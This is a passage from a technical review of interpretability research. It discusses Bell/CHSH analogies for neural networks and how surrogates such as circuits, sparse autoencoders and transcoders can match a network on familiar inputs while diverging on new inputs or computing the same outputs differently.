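The CHSH value can exceed 2 only because the four averages come from four different networks. If one fixed network performed all four tasks, each input would give four definite scores, and the CHSH proof would apply with the input in the role of λ. The value then could not exceed 2, as Wu and colleagues say. The excess therefore shows that what a network learns for one task depends on the other task it is trained on. With three hidden units, the XOR output on the right was correct 95% of the time when the left side learned to copy, but 86% when the left side also learned XOR.

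The singlet state has no such effect, because each side alone gives +1 half the time whatever the distant setting. Unlike quantum theory, the networks therefore break Bell's assumptions in a way that shows in one side's results alone. Training uses both tasks to set the weights, so the left-hand task can influence the output on the right.

Wu and colleagues attribute the excess to a lack of capacity, and its disappearance in larger networks supports them. But S is a poor measure of capacity. It is below 2 with one or two hidden units, where capacity is even shorter, and it exceeds 2 only when one combination of tasks is much harder than the others. They found similar rises and falls in larger models:

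- In image networks that read two handwritten digits, S reached 2.96, which is more than quantum theory allows.
- In BERT, a language model from 2018, it reached 2.22 on a mixture of different tasks but never exceeded 2 when all the tasks were of the same kind.
- In Qwen3-8B, a larger language model, it reached only 2.05.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On Emergences of Non-Classical Statistical Characteristics in Classical Neural Networks* (Zhao, Wu and Hou, 2026), reports values above 2 in all 50 runs with three hidden units, and about 3.5 in some. It attributes them to "implicit communication", in which the two outputs pull the weights of the shared hidden units in conflicting directions during training. Someone who watched only one output's errors could therefore tell that the other had a difficult task. This plausibly explains how one task affects the other, but the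 communication takes place during training, and each network's weights are fixed once training ends.

The study's figures for BERT suggest that S adds little information beyond ordinary accuracy scores. When S peaked at 2.19, BERT answered 93.9% of mathematics questions correctly if its other task was judging sentiment, and 84.6% if its other task was common-sense reasoning. For that second pair of tasks, the reported correlation is 0.604, close to the 0.599 that the accuracies alone would give if errors on the two tasks were independent.

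The comparison with Bell's models is useful for surrogates of separately trained networks. An explanation of how one network performs a task may fail for another network that learned the same task alongside a different second task. A CHSH value above 2 can reveal that the networks perform the shared task differently, but it cannot show that a single trained network has no readable surrogate.

### CHSH values from prompts

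Researchers have run Bell tests on language models, using prompts as the measurement settings. Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), asked ChatGPT and Gemini for a good example of "The Animal Acts". For the animal, the prompt offers either a horse and a bear or a tiger and a cat. For the sound, it offers either growls and whinnies or snorts and meows. The model picks a combination, such as "The Tiger Growls". Over 81 repetitions, ChatGPT's answers gave a CHSH value of 2.25 with a prompt that encouraged imagination and 3.09 with a neutral one. Gemini's answers gave 2.12 and 4, respectively. An earlier test with 81 people gave 2.42.

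Both settings appear in the same prompt, so the model's choice of animal can depend on the sounds on offer. With the neutral prompt, ChatGPT chose the tiger over the cat in 78% of cases when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but in 4% when they were snorts and meows. The choice shifts because cats meow, which is an ordinary interaction between two parts of an input.

In response to the first version of the paper, Sienicki (2026) objected that calculating a CHSH value from prompts is not in itself a Bell test. Bell's argument assumes locality and measurement independence, but a language model's internal state normally depends on the whole prompt. Sienicki added that a value of 4 cannot indicate stronger quantum entanglement, because quantum theory allows at most 2.83. A fairer test would use isolated copies of the model for the two sides and choose their settings at random.

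Some statistical tests allow for settings that influence the other side's average. *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (2024) applied two of them to word probabilities from BERT. It found 77,118 contextual cases with one test and almost 37 million with the other. "Contextual" roughly means that no single joint distribution accounts for all the measured combinations. But BERT reads both settings together, so an ordinary program with access to the full sentence could produce the same results.

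In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026), Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues gave four isolated copies of a language model the same sentence with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Each copy had a different persona, such as a surgeon or a bus driver, which served as the setting. They then sorted each interpretation into one of two meanings, scored +1 and −1. They tested 32 models, with ten trials for each configuration. S exceeded 2 in 577 of 1,621 configurations, or 35.6%.

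They conclude that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can reproduce such results, which would limit what circuits and similar explanations can achieve. This published version of the argument from Bell to surrogates goes further than the experiment allows. Four copies that share only a sentence form a local model, because each copy's answer depends on the sentence, its own persona and its own random numbers, but not on another copy's persona. With enough trials, S therefore cannot exceed 2. Any value above 2 must come from chance, from how the answers are sorted or from how the correlations are calculated.

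Chance could account for many of the values of S above 2, since every model's values cluster near 2. If the four correlations are each about ½ in size and come from ten separate trials, chance alone would make S vary between configurations with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.55. Agostino and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.64 for individual models.

An earlier paper with the same design, *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), shows how much results from short runs can vary. Two runs of five trials gave 2.8 and 1.2. A run of 50 trials gave 2.33, but the longest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83. The paper cautions that a value above 2 could occur because one side's setting directly influences the other side's answers.

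Even a reliable excess would not establish the conclusion about internal states. A language model is a program, and its weights, its prompt and the random numbers used to pick each word together determine its output. These definite values fully account for its answers, including those that change with the persona. That account is far too long to read, but Bell's theorem does not explain this practical obstacle.

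## Surrogates that match on familiar inputs and diverge on new ones

Researchers test whether a surrogate still matches its network on new inputs by building the surrogate with one set of inputs and comparing it with the network on another. Friedman and colleagues began with a task in which every answer is either right or wrong.

### Nested brackets

The task is to close brackets in the right order. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The training data had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets.

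They trained small two-layer transformers. The first layer appears to compute the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer uses attention to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It computes a vector of 32 numbers for the current position (the query) and another for each position it could attend to (the keys). The positions whose keys best match the query get the most attention.

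Friedman and colleagues made the second layer easier to read in three ways:

- Fewer directions: they found the directions along which the queries and keys vary most, kept the first few and discarded the rest.
- Clusters: they sorted the vectors into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One position: they gave all the attention to the position with the best match and none to the others.

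The first two methods require data, in this case 1,000 training strings, while the third requires none. Each simplified network was then compared with the original on test sets of 20,000 strings.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the network | With four directions | With one-position attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with different bracket types | Perfect | Almost always the same prediction | Close match |
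| New patterns | Almost perfect | Clearly worse match | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Clearly worse match | Slightly more accurate than the network |

Someone who tested only familiar patterns would conclude that four of the 32 directions explain the second layer. Clustering gave a similar result. Both surrogates make the network look worse on new strings than it is. One-position attention makes it look better than it is on deeply nested strings, where the network sometimes gives the most attention to the correct bracket but enough to others to get the answer wrong. Restricting attention to one position removes that error.

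Long strings have so many possible patterns that nearly every fresh string from the training distribution has a new one, and results on these strings were almost the same as on the long strings with new patterns. The surrogates therefore failed on typical inputs. A random sample from the training distribution would have revealed this, but the familiar set contained no string longer than 30. Only the deeper strings lie outside what the network was trained on.

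### Why small features matter on new inputs

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified networks keep only the features that the original represents most strongly. The method ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, which may have little to do with how much the output depends on them. A direction that accounts for 1% of the variation is among the first removed, even if the network's output depends on it for every difficult string.

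One strong feature in the bracket network is whether the depth is odd or even. If a short string has only one open bracket at an odd depth, that feature is enough to find it. If brackets are open at depths 3, 5 and 7, the network also needs a finer measure of depth. The errors fit this account. On the shorter strings with new patterns, the simplified networks usually attended too far back, and they missed by an even number of positions.

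The choice of data may also contribute. None of the 1,000 strings was deeper than ten, so the method could not pick out directions that matter only at greater depths. A version with eight directions made much the same errors as the network at shallow depths, but it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the network still did well. Adding deeper strings to the data might narrow the gap, but it might not close it, because a feature can be present in the data and still be too weak for the method to select.

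In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in functions written in the programming language Java, then simplified one attention head at a time. (A head is a unit that computes its own pattern of attention; these networks had 16.) Among characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified version agreed with it consistently more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

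The gap was widest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. One head seems to handle these repeats by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Cutting its vectors from 64 directions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the unseen languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on the neighbouring text.

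The surrogate and the network showed no visible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. In code written by people, the surrounding text often makes the next bracket predictable, so a precise measure of depth may be unnecessary. A surrogate can therefore still match the network on some kinds of new input.

These networks were small, and each test simplified only one part. Simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

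### Every subcircuit of an XOR network

Some networks are small enough for a computer to list every subcircuit, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep. One experiment did this with a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network has two hidden layers with two neurons each.

Several groups of neurons give the right answer on all four standard inputs, and each group works with several sets of connections. Choosing the smallest subcircuit does not identify a unique one, because some of these subcircuits have the same number of connections arranged differently.

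The next step was to compare these subcircuits with the network elsewhere. One test added random noise to the inputs and another stretched them, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10). The results depended on how the network had learned XOR:

- After training on noisy inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the two best subcircuits behaved so similarly that neither test could separate them.
- After training with almost no noise, the leading subcircuits differed widely away from the four standard inputs. One was better under noise and another was better on stretched inputs, so the ranking depended on the test.

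Training on the four points alone does not constrain the network's outputs elsewhere. Training with noise teaches the network the right answer in a region around each point, and in this experiment the subcircuits also matched the network more closely there. A surrogate may therefore be more trustworthy in regions where training has constrained the network, although two versions of one tiny network are weak evidence for a general rule.

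### Circuits on reworded prompts

Similar tests on language models have used the circuit in GPT-2 that identifies who receives something. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". According to the usual account, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice, rules it out and outputs the other.

If that account is right, the circuit should fail when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by adding "Mary was happy" to the prompt, and then a further sentence about Mary. They used 200 prompts of each kind. The scores below are the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

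| Prompts | Network | Circuit | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The network's confidence in the answer fell sharply, while the circuit's hardly changed. This is because researchers run a circuit on its own by replacing everything outside it with average values, and this circuit lets only the second "John" reach the heads that detect repeats. The circuit therefore always rules out John. In the full network, the repeated "Mary" reaches those heads too, and the two repeats compete.

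Most of the heads still did the jobs described in the original account. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the original heads and mostly the same connections, with overlaps of 92% and 85%. The original circuit had the right heads but lacked a few connections that matter only when the second name is repeated.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested for such failures more widely in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a separate circuit in GPT-2 and in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, keeping 5% of the model's connections. They then tried each circuit on another variant of the same task and compared it with that variant's own circuit. Among 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred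 in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

When each direction is counted separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. A transfer counted as a failure if the loss was larger than sampling noise could explain, so some failures may be small. Others were large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means the circuit separates the right answer from a wrong one as strongly as the full network does, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. As the distance between the two positions grew, the loss increased and the circuits shared fewer connections.

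### Rare errors within the tested distribution

A surrogate can fail in the same way even when the source of the inputs doesn't change, if inputs that need its missing parts are rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) divided prompts for the name task by whether GPT-2 answered correctly. Four circuits, found by different methods, gave GPT-2's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

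GPT-2 made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. The best-known circuit agreed with GPT-2 on almost 99% of the prompts but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. Anyone using the circuit to study GPT-2's mistakes would usually see it give the right answer on the prompts GPT-2 got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the circuit's missing parts and added 63 combinations of head and position, restoring each head's output at that position. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same form reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

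Some of the restored parts carry information about the object being given. The object should not affect who receives it, and on most prompts its influence is too weak to change the answer. In the enlarged circuit, replacing this information with what the word "snack" would have supplied corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. These results support Friedman and colleagues' explanation for the bracket network, since restoring the weak influences here brought back most of the lost agreement.

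Circuits may do worse on the network's errors partly because those errors tend to be close calls, which a small discrepancy could reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank, but on the name task every circuit still did worse on the errors. The rarity of errors among the examples used to find a circuit doesn't fully explain the gap either. In one set of science questions, the network got 38% of those examples wrong, yet the circuit still reproduced only 54% of the network's wrong answers, compared with 80% of its right ones.

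### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs values from inside a network as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, whereas a transcoder predicts the values the network computes next. Researchers hope each feature stands for something recognizable, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories with almost no spelling mistakes, then trained sparse autoencoders on its internal values. As they added typos to the stories, the number of active features rose steadily, and with a typo in every word it was nearly 30% higher than on clean text. The autoencoders' reconstructions of the internal values were also often less accurate.

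They found a similar rise in active features in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Typos in 5% of the words also cut its score on a broad exam benchmark from 66.7% to 51.0%. These measurements do not show how far the model's outputs would change if the rebuilt values replaced the real ones. They do show a practical advantage of this type of surrogate, since one can calculate its reconstruction error for every new input and treat a high error as a warning.

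Surrogates can also fail on new combinations of familiar features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three hidden quantities. The training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing pair, even when they were given the true quantities during training. Sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each input, recovered all three. The additive surrogate for the product of two inputs similarly failed on the one combination its tests had left out.

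People also use single features as detectors. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the language model Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question has an answer in the accompanying passage. The best were right about 80% of the time on the kind of question used to find them. Several also worked on equations with missing values, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions. Simple linear detectors trained on the model's internal values reached about 90% on the original questions, but their results on other kinds also varied widely. The autoencoder contained better features for some of the other data sets, but the search on the original questions had missed them.

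### Surrogates that held up

Some surrogates kept working on changed inputs. In Rai and colleagues' tests, all nine pairs of circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, across all three models. One-position attention matched the bracket network on new patterns, but not on deeper strings. In these cases the surrogate seems to have contained everything the network used on the new inputs. Where surrogates failed, the network usually used something the surrogate lacked, such as a finer measure of depth or a second repeated name.

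Broader data can help capture those extras. Rai and colleagues found one circuit from an equal mixture of additions and questions about boxes. It scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes, about as well as or better than circuits found for each task alone. The circuit found from additions alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. But the mixed circuit mostly combined the connections of the two separate circuits, so its good scores on both tasks did not mean the network handled them in the same way.

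Other reported successes are in task accuracy rather than agreement with the network. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in image classifiers that do not depend on which example pictures are used to find them. They repeated the search 1,000 times, each time leaving out about 60% of the pictures at random, and kept only the parts that almost every search selected. On a set of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly, ordinary circuits 60% and the stable circuits 94%.

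The stable circuits were poor surrogates on these photographs. If the network is right on 7% and the circuit on 94%, they can agree on at most 13%. The circuits' accuracy is also easier to achieve than it looks, because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100%. A similar caution applies to *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), which found that autoencoder features classified unfamiliar images better than the network's original values did. One type of autoencoder also rebuilt the internal values for such images well, which is more direct evidence that a surrogate still matched the network.

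Usually nobody knows in advance whether a network will handle a new input in the familiar way. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, check this for each input. They start from an algorithm that other researchers have already proposed for a task, and from the internal values that carry its key variable. The check then has three steps:

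1. Run the network on the new prompt and record those values.
2. Insert them into several familiar prompts that the network answers correctly.
3. See whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. If they do, expect the network's answer to the new prompt to be right.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B with ten kinds of changed prompt, and it beat the other methods on eight. When the names in the task about giving came from another language, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The check scored a right answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with at most 76.7% for the network's own confidence and 50% for guessing.

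The method predicts whether the network will be right, but not which wrong answer it will give, and it has to run the network on every new prompt. It also depends on knowing the algorithm the network uses. For exam questions on many subjects, where researchers know only a small part of how the network finds its answers, the method had a much smaller advantage over the network's confidence. With distracting text added to the questions, the method scored 81% and the network's confidence scored 77%.

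## Surrogates that give the same outputs by a different computation

Bell's turned setting and Kochen and Specker's disk give the same probabilities by different rules, and a surrogate can likewise match a network's outputs without computing them the same way. This matters most for transcoders, because people read them as an account of how the network reached its answer.

### What the training rewards

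A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each word separately. A transcoder takes the place of an MLP layer. It consists of many features, each with a list of input weights w, a threshold t and an output vector d. For a layer input x, a feature's activity is

activity = ReLU(w·x − t), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

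The transcoder multiplies each feature's d by its activity and adds up the results to predict the layer's output. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps the result readable. In *Circuit Tracing*, each feature's penalty rises with its activity and then levels off, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

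That paper uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Anthropic trained versions with 300,000 to 10 million features for an 18-layer model. In the replacement model, the transcoder's predictions replace all the MLP outputs, and the attention layers work as before.

Neither term of the training objective compares the transcoder's steps with the network's. A transcoder can therefore score well even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the network, as Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A transcoder for a single layer has limited room to go wrong because it has to predict that layer's output in one step, but Olah showed with a toy model that it can still learn a wrong mechanism.

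### A transcoder that memorizes one input

The network in the toy model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In most training inputs, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder learns almost exactly the network's own units when it is trained only on these inputs.

Olah then repeated one input, p, many times in the transcoder's training data. This input has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p. The penalty on activity favors this feature because it gives the same output at p with one active unit, while the network's own method needs three. Such features appear only when training both repeats a point and penalizes activity.

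A simple version of the feature is ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), with its value going to each of the first three outputs. If no other feature is active, the results are as follows:

| First three inputs | Network | Memorizing feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

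Lowering the second input by 0.1 should change only the second output, but it lowers all three. In a trained transcoder, other features can partly correct this error. Olah's transcoder still had features for the three separate numbers, altered so that they were inactive at p.

Fresh inputs from the same source would rarely expose the fault. The simple version is active only when the first three numbers add up to more than 2, so all three must be positive and fairly large. If each number is nonzero one time in ten, the simple version is active for about one random input in 48,000. The repeated point activates the feature far more often, but the output is right at that point.

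The feature is wrong here because the network processes p the same way as any other input. The same feature would accurately describe a network that had memorized p.

### Matching derivatives

The fault shows up in the derivatives at p, which give the change in each output per small change in each input. For the first three numbers, these derivatives form a 3×3 table called the Jacobian. In the network, each input affects only its own output, so the table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. In the simple memorizing feature, every input affects all three outputs equally, so all nine entries are 1.

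Olah therefore added a third term to the training objective, the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. At p, six entries differ by 1, so the simple memorizing feature would add 6 to the objective, while the network's own method would add nothing. Computing whole tables would take too much computation for a large layer, so Olah instead compared how the two outputs change when the input moves slightly in a random direction, which on average amounts to the same comparison. With this term, the memorizing feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly mixed together.

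A transcoder could include features with very large weights and high thresholds. These features would be barely active, so they would add little to a penalty on activation size, but they would still have large derivatives. A penalty on the number of active features, however strongly they activate, reduces the benefit of including them.

Olah doesn't expect a perfect match in real models, because they probably represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. If a concept uses ten neurons, activating it also produces small derivatives that belong to the other concepts those neurons help represent. A transcoder that copied every derivative would copy these side effects too. Olah calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

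Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well the derivatives match in real models. Their score is the cosine similarity between the two tables, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The score was about 0.3 for transcoders of Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. The simple memorizing feature would score 0.58 at p.

Nearly all of the 0.3 came from features whose weights closely matched a single neuron in the original layer. The remaining features together scored about 0.05, and they tended to change when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder again from a different random start. Of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second run. That is close to the 20,480 there would be if each neuron in the layer supplied one feature for its positive values and one for its negative values.

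A low score alone doesn't prove the mechanism is wrong, because some mismatch is expected. But features that depend on the random start are hard to accept as parts of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked only at derivatives, not at larger changes. They did find some readable features that no single neuron provides, such as one for the colour red.

They also found that predicting a layer's output more accurately does not always make a better replacement model. As an alternative to transcoders, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction. These neurons predicted the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting model's next-word probabilities were closer to those of the original model.

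### A two-step computation replaced by a lookup table

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps, because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues demonstrated this on a network whose steps they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

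e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 if not.

The cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers' outputs on all 16 possible inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four of them stand for the four input combinations that make the answer true, and each of the other four detects that one of the pairs is equal. Together they write the final answer without using e, f, g or h. A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also matched every output, but its second-layer features read those four values.

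This example shows that two algorithms can match on every intermediate value and still be different. The lookup table gets e, f, g, h and i right, but it doesn't compute i from the other four. If the connection between the layers were blocked, the network would always give 0, while the lookup table would still give 1 for four of the inputs.

The penalty for active features encourages such shortcuts. In the usual version, a feature's penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all its output vectors. If a feature writes to four layers with strength 1 each, that length is √4 = 2, so before the penalty levels off, the feature is penalized half as much as four separate features. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, which would remove this advantage. Another researcher who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active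 features were spread across layers, so the lower penalty may not fully explain the shortcuts.

In real language models, nobody knows the true steps, so the evidence is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, they added up how much each layer's features contributed to the predicted word. Almost all of it came from the first two layers in the cross-layer version, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers in the ordinary one. Both results would appear if early features were replacing later steps, but also if the ordinary transcoders were repeating the same feature across layers, which is the duplication that cross-layer transcoders were designed to remove.

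A reader of the study asked for a test of the hand-built network on inputs other than 1 and −1. The reader thought the example would be more convincing if the network's outputs differed from the surrogate's on some of those inputs. Lange replied that the test might be worth trying on real language models too. But he did not accept that passing it would be enough to show that the computation is the same, and gave his example of the two ways to multiply.

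His reservation applies even to this small network. One can write a one-step version by hand with four units. The first is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), and the others reverse the sign of a − b, of c − d, or of both. Their sum equals the network's final output for all inputs between −1 and 1. Outside that range the two can differ. For example, at a = 1, b = 1, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the network gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. The trained lookup table has different weights and might fail sooner, but a surrogate that lacks the second step entirely could pass a test limited to fractions between −1 and 1.

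### How often replacement models agree with the original

The most widely quoted agreement rate for a full replacement model, one with no corrections added, is 50%. This is the share of prompts on which the replacement built from the largest transcoder tested in *Circuit Tracing* had the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model. The prompts resembled ordinary training text, but Anthropic kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Excluding easy tokens probably lowered the score, though the removal of the model's mistakes probably raised it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still gives about 50% for full replacement.

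Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. Each transcoder is trained on values from inside the original network, but in the replacement model, later transcoders receive values that earlier ones have distorted. Their inputs therefore differ from their training data even when the prompt is familiar.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports a far higher match rate, 98.7% for its smallest model and between 97.3% and 98.7% for its three larger Qwen-3 models, which have up to 14 billion parameters. Each rate covers 150 prompts, so it corresponds to two to four mismatches. The prompts ask a model to extract a fact from a conversation, decide what to do with a stored fact, or answer a question from memory. They stop partway through a fixed format, and in the second task the next word has to be one of four commands. The paper also adds error corrections when it traces circuits, and if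 the agreement test included them, they would have forced some of the matches. The gap between 50% and 98.7% therefore doesn't show how much transcoders have improved.

Results for images also depend on what gets replaced. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of an image generator without corrections and compared the two models on 512 prompts. The new images kept the composition and the placement of objects but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image-recognition model stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

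### Mechanisms that the surrogate leaves out

A network can use a mechanism that its surrogate lacks. For example, the lookup table has no second step, but the hand-built network cannot give the right answer without one.

Lange and colleagues found a possible case in Gemma 2 2B when they traced how the model predicts "sell" in the MIT License, a standard license for free software. The license contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The ordinary transcoders had one group of features that promotes forms of "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb group. Its circuit ran almost directly from the first two layers to the answer, as if the model had memorized the text.

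The verb features were not specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 prompts without them. When the team pushed the features in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". This shows that the features can change the answer, but not that Gemma relies on them when it recites the licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be correct in this case, with the ordinary transcoders adding steps the model doesn't take.

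Other gaps come from how researchers build the graphs. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* hold attention fixed, so they record what information moved between words but not why it moved. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Anthropic suspects that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the graph leaves out. Whatever the transcoders fail to predict enters the graph as an error term, which has effects but no recorded causes. Researchers then usually remove about nine tenths of the graph's nodes to make it readable, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

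An auditor who finds that a surrogate doesn't use an applicant's postcode therefore can't conclude that the network ignores postcodes. To check, she would have to change the postcode and run the network itself.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may be one of many that do. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted such circuits in networks small enough to search completely. One XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each had 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. Each circuit also had, on average, several hundred possible readings, which assign every unit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with the unit's values.

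No network in the study had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. The median number of readings grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. These totals are so large partly because two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, so a reading has few cases to match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

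However, different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt gives five words, then a target word and ten unrelated words, then repeats the first five. The model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture of these. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

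Most of the variation between circuits in the largest model came from repeating the search. Two circuits overlapped by 38.5% if they were from the same band and by 36.6% if they were from different bands. The circuits looked specialized because those from the same band overlapped more and, in the four bigger models, circuits for rarer words were larger.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections found in every condition and added those found for only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own condition. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The team calls this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits' structural differences don't correspond to different computations.

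The tests detected real specialization in small models that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on a task with two rules, which relied on different components. Many studies score circuits more leniently, keeping all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit uses any of them. Here, that raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and would have hidden much of the variation in the copying circuits.

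In the XOR networks, the competing explanations assign different operations to the units or place the same operation in different units, whereas in the copying task, the search keeps different connections from what seems to be one mechanism with redundant paths. A researcher who finds two circuits for one behaviour can't tell from their diagrams which situation applies. Running each circuit on the other's inputs helps, and so does repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

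Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of transcoder features vary in the same way. Many of those features change when someone retrains the transcoder, so the circuits may well change too.

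## Finding a divergence by sampling and search

A single input on which a surrogate and a network give different outputs proves that they diverge. An auditor can look for one by drawing inputs at random or by searching for inputs on which the two are likely to disagree. Random tests support a precise conclusion even when they find no disagreement. A search often finds rare disagreements much sooner, but a failed search is harder to interpret.

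### What a run of matches shows

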